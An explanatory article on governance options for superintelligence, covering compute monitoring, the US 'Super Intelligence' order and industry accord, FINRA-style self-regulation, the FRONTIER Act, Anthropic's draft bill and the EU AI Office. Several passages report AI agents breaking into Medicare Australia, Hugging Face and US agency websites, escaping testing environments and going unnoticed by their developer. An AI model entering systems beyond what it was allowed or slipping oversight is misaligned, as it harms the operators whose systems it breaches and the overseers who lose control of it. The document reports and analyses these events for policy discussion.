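# Coordinating bodies for superintelligence: mandate, enforcement, information sharing and national interests

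## What superintelligence means and what a coordinating body does

Superintelligence, which researchers often call ASI (artificial superintelligence), is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A coordinating body is a national or international institution that aligns what several agencies, companies or states do about advanced AI. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed rival plans for such a body to deal with superintelligence, ranging from a White House task force to a treaty agency with its own inspectors.

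Definitions of ASI differ slightly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt ASI development. An AI company's chief executive whom Giella (2026) interviewed for *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* used the looser phrase "virtually every field". The difference matters little, because a system that outdid every scientist, engineer and military planner would raise the same problems even if it wrote mediocre poems.

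The distinction between ASI and artificial general intelligence (AGI) matters more. AGI performs at about human level across all cognitive work. Scher and colleagues expect AGI to come first and worry that it could speed up the development of ASI, because AI that can do an AI researcher's job can help build its own successor, which can build the next one faster.

As of the end of 2026, no publicly known system meets the definition of ASI. The strongest models beat most specialists at some kinds of programming and mathematics, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. But they also fail at a lot of work that a competent colleague would finish in an afternoon. Nobody can say with confidence how far off ASI is. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited forecasters whose median estimates for when AI would automate AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. Giella reports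 that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has since warned that superintelligence is coming soon.

### The US government's "SI"

Since September 2026, "superintelligence" has had a second meaning in the United States. On 22 September, President Donald Trump announced at the United Nations that his country would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence". He also rejected international control of the technology as a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). He complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, Stanciuc writes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). Trump then let his social media followers choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

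A week after the speech, he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording (*Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, 2026).

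The order changes the name "AI" to "SI" but keeps the definition that US law already gives for AI: a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. That definition covers spam filters and the programs that suggest films on streaming services. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition of "SI" for Congress, which might replace the statute's definition of AI.

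The president's change of wording matters because the phrase he picked was "an existing term of art", as Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'*, and news coverage now confuses the two meanings. In November 2026 Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards told the broadcaster CNBC that the two had agreed that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". A reader who knows the technical term would wrongly conclude that the two leading AI powers had reached an understanding about superintelligence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes an understanding about military decisions that use artificial intelligence, which covers systems that armies already have. The mistake is easy to make. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans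 Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent's "SI" and spells it out as "superintelligence".

The names of institutions are ambiguous in the same way. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, coordinates federal work on AI in general, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). The Energy Department has made awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the twelve projects that Giella counted in one list still have "AI" in their titles. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". A reader therefore has to look up which systems an American body's powers cover, because its name is a poor guide.

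### Why governments can see frontier development

A programmer can write most software on a laptop, in any country, without anyone noticing. The most capable AI models are different because of how developers make them. Such a model consists of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set through training rather than by hand. During training, computers run huge quantities of text and other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the numbers slightly, over and over. The computing power this takes is called "compute". It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP.

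A common rule of thumb gives that total for a simple model, one that uses all its parameters on every piece of data:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments into which developers split text) takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a 6 followed by 24 zeros. Scher and colleagues give similar figures for two models from 2025, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both models were a little behind that year's leaders.

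Numbers of this size mean little until one divides them by the speed of a machine. Suppose that a specialised AI chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a round figure of the right order for chips of the mid-2020s, and that any number of chips can share the work perfectly. Training then takes:

| Size of training run | 1 chip | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 116 days | 2.8 hours | under 2 minutes |
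| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 years | 12 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,200 years | 3.2 years | 12 days |

Real clusters are slower because chips spend time waiting for one another. Even on these generous assumptions, a frontier developer (a company or state project that trains the most capable models) needs ten thousand chips to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in four months.

Buying and running that many chips leaves traces. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A government with access to the order books of a few firms can estimate who owns how many chips. A data centre with a hundred thousand of them, plus cooling, draws well over a hundred megawatts, about as much as a small city. It needs a grid connection and usually planning permission,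 and satellites can photograph it. This is why Scher and colleagues consider verification practical. Verification means checking, by inspection or technical means, that a party does what it promised.

Monitoring chips has limits. From the outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one running an existing model for customers (inference). Better algorithms and data also let developers get more out of each FLOP every year, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028 will be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025, "potentially much more" in the words of Scher and colleagues. The finished model is a file that fits on a portable drive, even with a trillion parameters at one or two bytes each. If the developer publishes the parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Governments can therefore monitor the training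 of a frontier model far more easily than they can track copies of it.

### Four functions

Proposals for an ASI coordinating body borrow heavily from older institutions, four of which come up very often.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations advisory panel, founded in 1988, in which scientists assess the published research on climate change for nearly all the world's governments. It does no research of its own and cannot order any state to cut its emissions. Its influence comes from having government delegates approve the summary of each report line by line after scientists draft it. This process is slow and favours cautious wording, but a government cannot easily dispute a sentence it has approved. An advisory body of this kind requires little from its members because it can work mostly from published research.

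The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has set common standards for international air travel since the 1940s. They cover matters such as pilots' licences, the airworthiness of aircraft and the investigation of accidents. A member state that departs from a standard must notify the others. ICAO audits how well states supervise their own airlines, but it leaves grounding aircraft and issuing fines to national regulators because it has no power to do either. Countries can also put strong pressure on one another by refusing entry to airlines whose home regulator falls short. For AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already writes voluntary standards and guidelines at national level.

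Inspection goes further, because outsiders have to enter places that a state would rather keep private. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, verifies that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Most states have promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons and have accepted the agency's safeguards. They declare what nuclear material they hold and where, and inspectors visit, measure it, and install cameras and seals. When the agency's board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it reports the case to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions but does not always agree to. So even the IAEA, the usual model for "inspect and enforce", detects violations but leaves punishment to another institution. It also promotes nuclear energy, so it is less purely a policing body than its reputation suggests.

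The last function is to develop the technology jointly. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 to build machines too costly for any one of them. Member states pay roughly in proportion to national income and govern the laboratory through a council. The founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to publish its results. A "CERN for AI" would train models itself, so it would need chips, electricity and staff on the scale of a frontier developer. Its members would also have to decide who may use the models.

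Most plans for ASI give one body several of these functions. Governments can ignore advice and standards, though they lose some reputation or market access by doing so. Inspection and joint development require states to give up some secrecy or control, and most of the disagreement is about these two functions.

### Five questions for any proposal

A plan that names a function has still left most of the design open. Whoever drafts one has to answer the following.

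1. Mandate. Which tasks and powers does the body have, and where do they stop? A body with authority over "SI" in the American legal sense would be responsible for spam filters. One with authority over ASI alone would have nothing to govern until ASI existed. Drafters who want something in between need a trigger, a measurable condition such as an amount of compute or a tested ability at which a rule begins to apply.

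2. Membership. Who belongs, and who decides? The founders might be two powerful states, a group of allies or every country in the world. Companies hold most of the expertise and the chips, so their place needs settling too, as do the voting rules and any right of veto.

3. Enforcement. How would anyone detect a breach, and what would follow? The possible consequences run from bad publicity through fines and the loss of chip supplies to sanctions or force, and some of them are open only to states.

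4. Information sharing. What must developers and governments disclose, and to whom? An evaluator may need to see how a model behaves, how its developer trained it, and reports of incidents, events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm or acts outside its operators' control. Some of the same information would help a competitor, a thief or a hostile intelligence service.

5. National industry. Can a country build up its own chips, data centres and AI companies and still cooperate on safety? Governments want the income and the independence, and few will join a body that they expect to keep them behind. A domestic industry can also give a state the specialists and the bargaining power to take part, along with a reason to resist any rule that slows its own companies.

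## The case for national leadership with voluntary rules

President Trump's administration wants American companies to build the most capable AI before China does and to manage its safety themselves, in contact with a few senior officials who report to the president. Other countries may adopt the resulting practices, but they would have no vote on them. Much of the plan's appeal is that it requires very little of anyone.

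### The argument for a lead

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this case in May 2026, while American and Chinese delegations in Beijing were discussing guardrails for AI. He told CNBC that it was "of utmost importance" that the United States stay ahead, and that China wanted to talk because the United States was in the lead. He doubted that there would be any discussions if China were ahead. He said the plan was to build in American practices and values and "then roll those out to the world", as Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

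If somebody is going to build extremely capable AI whatever Washington does, the country whose companies build it first also learns first what the new models can do and can prepare. Bessent had a recent example in Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that had exposed major security holes in widely used software. The Treasury was working with the eleven largest banks to patch their software and planned to help smaller ones next. If a Chinese company had built Mythos first, American banks might have learned about the holes from an attacker. The leading country also has things to trade, such as access to models and chips.

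On this view, even a sensible safety rule is dangerous if it slows only American companies. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, called it "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Vice President JD Vance has also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) writes in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

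Supporters of national leadership see international control as even worse. Trump called it a "globalist scheme" at the United Nations. Supporters can back this slogan by arguing that a world body would give a say over American models to governments that have built nothing comparable, and to China, which would gain from any delay. Their objection to outside control still leaves room for direct talks with Beijing and for allies who want to adopt American standards.

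The bargaining power a lead brings is hard to judge. The May talks fit Bessent's account, but the delegations were working on a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models, which China has reason to want no matter who is ahead. The nuclear record is mixed. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under international control while it alone had the bomb. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own three years later. Supporters of negotiating from strength prefer the example of 1987, when Soviet leaders agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles after the United States had stationed similar ones in Europe. A government that expects to catch up soon has little reason to sign an agreement that would keep it behind, and after Kimi K3, Chinese leaders could reasonably expect to catch up.

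The administration has also been inconsistent about guarding the lead. Lawder notes that around the time of the Beijing summit, the administration cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. Bessent said he knew nothing about it and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, and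 that nobody asked any European company to sign.

The document is two pages long, and one of them holds the signatures. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company is to set up four layers of "controls and audits":

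1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, which assesses the same controls.
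4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord has the same structure that companies listed on American stock exchanges use to check their accounts: internal controls, an internal audit department, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of independent directors. For those companies, law and stock exchange rules require all of these checks, an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. The accord has no such legal duties or published opinion.

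Zuckerberg explained that the committee in the fourth layer belongs to each company's own board, so the reports stay inside the company and no public authority receives anything, as Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. They added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they would carry out the steps either way.

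It is unclear what would happen to a company that broke the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties or timetable, according to Stan. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, spoke of "consequences" for companies that break it but did not specify them, Görgen reports, while Trump said that the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory issues. A public promise can still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has long sued companies that break their own privacy policies, on the ground that a false promise deceives customers. It could try the same with a company that signed the accord and never hired an auditor.

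The signatories promised to fix problems, but they named no test result or level of ability at which a company must stop training a model or keep it from the public. This is a bigger gap for anyone worried about superintelligence, because an auditor could report that a company's controls were working as intended on a model that nobody should have built.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members include FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence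 Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds that Vance and Bessent are also members.

Trump said its purpose was to coordinate federal work "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests of all Americans. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

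No statute created the Force, and Stan notes that it has no budget. Its practical powers are therefore those its members hold in their other jobs. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, which can track foreign developers. Ferguson's commission can demand documents and take companies to court. Michael influences which AI the Pentagon buys, and Kupor influences how agencies recruit the specialists they lack.

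This arrangement is already awkward because Ferguson had opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies with which the Force is supposed to coordinate. The investigation, which also covers METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concerns AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that escaped their testing environments. Stan wrote on the day that Trump announced the Force that formal demands were due within weeks.

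The Force started work in mid-October, and its 120 days, counted from then, run out in February 2027. Its tone was firmer than the accord's. It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Even sympathetic observers see a difficult balance. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (Christoph, 2026), a commentary on the conservative site RedState, describes the job as reining in AI without "kneecapping" the American advantage.

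Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a more open-ended account in Athens in early October. When a reporter asked about the government's duty to stop AI laboratories from building systems that could threaten humanity, Rubio replied, "The US government has set up a process." He said that officials first had to understand the benefits and dangers and would then decide what part regulation should play, and that they had to move quickly because the technology was moving quickly. He also promised to work closely with allies, according to IANS's *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence* (2026). Trump's announcement had put American leadership first, but Rubio gave equal weight to how to "mitigate or prevent the dangers", and his account leaves binding rules possible.

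### Self-regulatory organisations and the FINRA model

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects the Force to let the industry write the rules. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, published in October 2026, Nguyen says most people missed the accord's promise to meet regularly. Clayton will probably use that promise as the basis for a self-regulatory organisation, through which an industry sets and enforces standards for its own members.

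The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Clayton knows it well because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA.

FINRA is a private organisation funded by fees and fines from its members. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations of this kind, and a firm that wants to sell securities to the public now generally has to join. FINRA drafts rules and submits them to the SEC, which must approve most of them before they take effect. It also sets the exams that individual brokers have to pass. Its examiners visit firms and read their records. When they find a violation, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm, and it can bar a broker from working for any member firm. The accused can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals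 court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the case.

So FINRA is much less voluntary than "self-regulation" suggests. The industry funds it and supplies the expertise, but the state makes membership compulsory and has final authority.

Several plans would bring this model to AI. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body in which independent technical experts would review AI models under federal oversight. Developers would submit each frontier model up to thirty days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published that month by Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy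 at the Council on Foreign Relations. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea. The same week, Claims Journal reported that Bessent had helped draft a similar plan, for a watchdog reporting to the SEC, and that Wiles was reviewing it.

Companies had a practical reason to be enthusiastic about an official watchdog. In June the government had used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily switched off two of them. OpenAI had changed another model at officials' request before releasing it. Both companies thought these interventions excessive. Without a predictable set of rules, they would remain subject to whatever officials decided at the time.

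OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. According to Görgen, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the laboratories would have to create it without the government. As of early October, nobody had said whether it would merge with any body the accord produces.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | White House accord |
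|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly all firms that sell securities to the public | Frontier developers, voluntarily at first | The six companies that signed |
| Who writes the rules | FINRA, with SEC approval | A standards body under federal oversight | The companies, at regular meetings |
| Who checks | FINRA's examiners | Independent technical experts | An internal team and an outside auditor |
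| Heaviest sanction | Expulsion from the business | Eventually, no release in the United States | None specified |

Nguyen thinks an AI version can work if the Force gets five things right: who sets the standards, whether the public and allies accept it, how it responds to national security incidents, how it makes open-weight models safe, and how it affects competition with China.

Standards come first because "no one will trust the six AI companies" to define safety and judge whether they have achieved it. Nguyen predicts the standards would cover whether AI can develop itself, how well it handles cyber attacks, biology and chemistry, and how controllable it is. Security agencies would also want to know whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups would want to know whether it leaks personal data. A national laboratory such as Sandia could represent the agencies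 in setting the standards, and a technology policy organisation could represent the public.

For legitimacy, Nguyen would add a second class of members, such as hospitals and banks that use the models, government laboratories and public interest groups. They would advise on standards, and if the companies ignored them, they could complain publicly or go to an official the Force appoints. Allies would get a forum too, starting with Britain's AI Security Institute. Nguyen also wants the companies and the Force to agree on how companies notify the government of major incidents.

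These additions would help, but brokers are easier to regulate than AI developers. FINRA has thousands of members, so it can expel one without disrupting the industry. An AI body would start with about six members, and expelling one might remove a fifth of the country's frontier research. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also argue that FINRA's examiners look at trades and accounts, for which settled standards exist, but there is no settled science of testing frontier models. They add that developers currently decide which outsiders see a model before release and on what terms, and that a body that saw every company's unreleased models would be among the world's most attractive espionage targets.

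They also worry about who provides the funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade the banks' own products, and many of the grades were far too generous. FINRA guards against capture by giving public representatives a majority on its board, though critics say these representatives can come to share the industry's view. The three authors would have neutral donors or the state pay for writing the standards, and spend the industry's money on shared testing equipment. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, takes a stricter view, arguing from the experience of finance that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

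### Can companies police themselves?

Görgen objects forcefully that, under the accord, the companies that lost control of their models will now supervise themselves. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the SEC, and OpenAI didn't notice until researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found out. OpenAI learned of the Australian intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Mascellino adds that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other people's systems without permission, and that Meta had also disclosed an incident.

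Defenders of the accord reply that developers should be responsible for safety. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump compared the accord to "a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and that Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang gave the commercial reason: "Safety is how trust is earned." A company whose agents break into hospitals will lose customers. The accord also gives companies no legal immunity, and a legal advocacy group has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion under California's anti-hacking law. Developers understand their models better than any official does, and they can change a test procedure in an afternoon, while Congress may take years to pass a statute. The accord still allows for laws if self-policing fails. Amodei, the signatory who has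 argued hardest for slowing down, called it only "a start".

This defence is reasonable for harms that companies notice, pay for and repair. It is weaker when customers never hear of a failure, and Transluce's discovery suggests that even the developer may not know of it. The Force's demand for incident reports would help if companies complied, but they cannot report failures they have missed. The defence hardly works for superintelligence, because the feared harm is permanent and nobody could sue or switch suppliers afterwards.

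Competition also discourages caution. Months before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI employees warned managers that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. The managers answered that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule, according to a New York Times investigation that Görgen cites. The accord's fourth layer is meant to address this by letting independent directors see problems that managers would rather ignore. But the intrusions happened even though OpenAI had already set up an independent board committee on safety in 2024 with the power to delay a release.

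## The case for national laws joined by shared standards

The White House accord leaves each company to check itself. Many lawmakers and some of the companies would rather give national regulators the legal authority to check companies, and then have the regulators of different countries agree on common tests and thresholds.

National governments already have most of the powers needed to enforce rules on AI companies. A state can summon executives, search offices, freeze bank accounts and imprison people, and its courts can restrain officials who abuse these powers. No international organisation has such powers over AI companies, and states would need years to create one, if they agreed to it at all. Only a few countries host frontier developers, so good laws in those countries would cover most of the dangerous work.

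Bank regulators have combined national laws with shared standards for half a century. After the German bank Herstatt collapsed in 1974 and left foreign banks unpaid, central bankers from the largest economies set up the Basel Committee, which has no legal authority. In 1988 its members agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, and governments wrote the rule into their own laws. More than a hundred countries eventually adopted it, partly because foreign partners distrusted banks from places with weaker rules. Most of these countries had no seat on the committee. The arrangement weakens when a big member loses interest. The committee finished tougher rules in 2017, but banks lobbied against them, and eight years later the United States still had not put them fully into force.

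Regulators in London, Brussels and Washington might all accept the same test of whether an AI model can help someone make a pathogen. A developer would run the test once, and no government would have to worry that its own test was driving companies to a country with laxer rules.

### Two bills in the US Congress

The United States matters most, because it is home to most of the leading developers. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of models for risks from cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic then drafted a bill and circulated it in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Safety advocates had expected a stricter bill. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked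 AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was "viscerally angry".

The critics compared the draft with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Both texts address risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and both rely on outside evaluators. They differ in how much power they give the government.

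Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own competence. The developer could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price, as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Commerce could do little to prevent this, because the draft gives it no power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model.

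The FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI developers to hire a licensed evaluator. The rule would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development, both over three years. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would issue the licences after reviewing each applicant's tests and methods, and would have to find the methods adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The Act would also shield licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could win only by proving wilful misconduct with "clear and convincing evidence", so evaluators would have little other reason to be careful if the Under Secretary were lax.

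The bill's safety standard is also looser than it sounds. Developers would have to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweighed it. Regulators judge medicines in much the same way, but a company that expected superintelligence to cure most diseases could use this standard to justify an enormous risk.

### Who can stop a model

Under either bill, an evaluator that concluded a model was about to escape its developer's control would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would then have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. Hashim notes that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objects that the draft does not tell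 the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act before any judge had looked at the case:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. It can halt training and internal use as well as release. The developer gets a chance to fix the problem beforehand unless the danger is too urgent.
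2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has thirty days from the request to hold it and decide. The government has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, and renew it each time on a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, which may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

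Anyone who breaks an order faces penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful offenders could go to prison for up to ten years. The government also has a tight timetable. If the developer asks for a hearing on day ten and the Secretary takes the full thirty days, five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts.

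The June export controls gave Anthropic reason to worry about the power to halt a model. A Secretary acting in bad faith could shut down a developer for 45 days, preside over the hearing, and let the order lapse without any court reviewing it, except on constitutional grounds. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, argued that this substantial power needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

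Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that Cimino's comparison with workplace and chemical safety emergencies fails because some AI accidents would be permanent. Mowshowitz therefore thinks the government should "take it down first" and argue afterwards. The government's only source of information inside the company would probably be an evaluator picked by the developer, Mowshowitz adds, so it would struggle to build a detailed independent case quickly.

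For superintelligence, Mowshowitz has the better argument, because wrongly delaying a suspension could do far more harm to everyone than a mistaken suspension that costs a company several weeks of revenue. Congress could address much of Anthropic's concern by letting a judge review a provisional order within days while the model stays off.

Both texts would also limit improvised interventions. Under the FRONTIER Act, even the president could use only these orders to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would bar other agencies from suspending a model, though Cimino says it does not affect export controls and other national security powers.

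### State laws

Several American states have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers related to catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The sponsors are targeting SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could also sue developers under parts of the federal law.

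Anthropic's draft would override much the same laws, and Hashim reports that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that blocking a model would probably become harder. After the criticism, Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". He promised a rewrite that would clarify the states' role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a company can shut a model down.

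| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Register and certify themselves | Need a federal licence |
| Who can stop a model | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it | The Secretary of Commerce |
| When a court gets involved | Before the order | After a final order |
| State laws on disclosure, audits and incidents | Overridden | Overridden |
| State power to suspend a model for catastrophic risk | Removed | Not specifically mentioned |

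The draft improves on its rival in places, and Hashim praises its provisions on company security, models that break containment and automated AI research. But it is rigid, and AI may change quickly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that AI might become fully able to improve itself in 2027. The FRONTIER Act is also rigid in one respect, because the Under Secretary could raise its compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

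Congress has passed neither text. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and a second committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still writing a different bill, which people on Capitol Hill thought was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

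### The EU's AI Office

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is already binding law. It has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

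The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the serious risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In 2025, independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

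The Commission's AI Office has enforced these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. When it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model, or take it off the European market. A developer that refuses, hides information or otherwise breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

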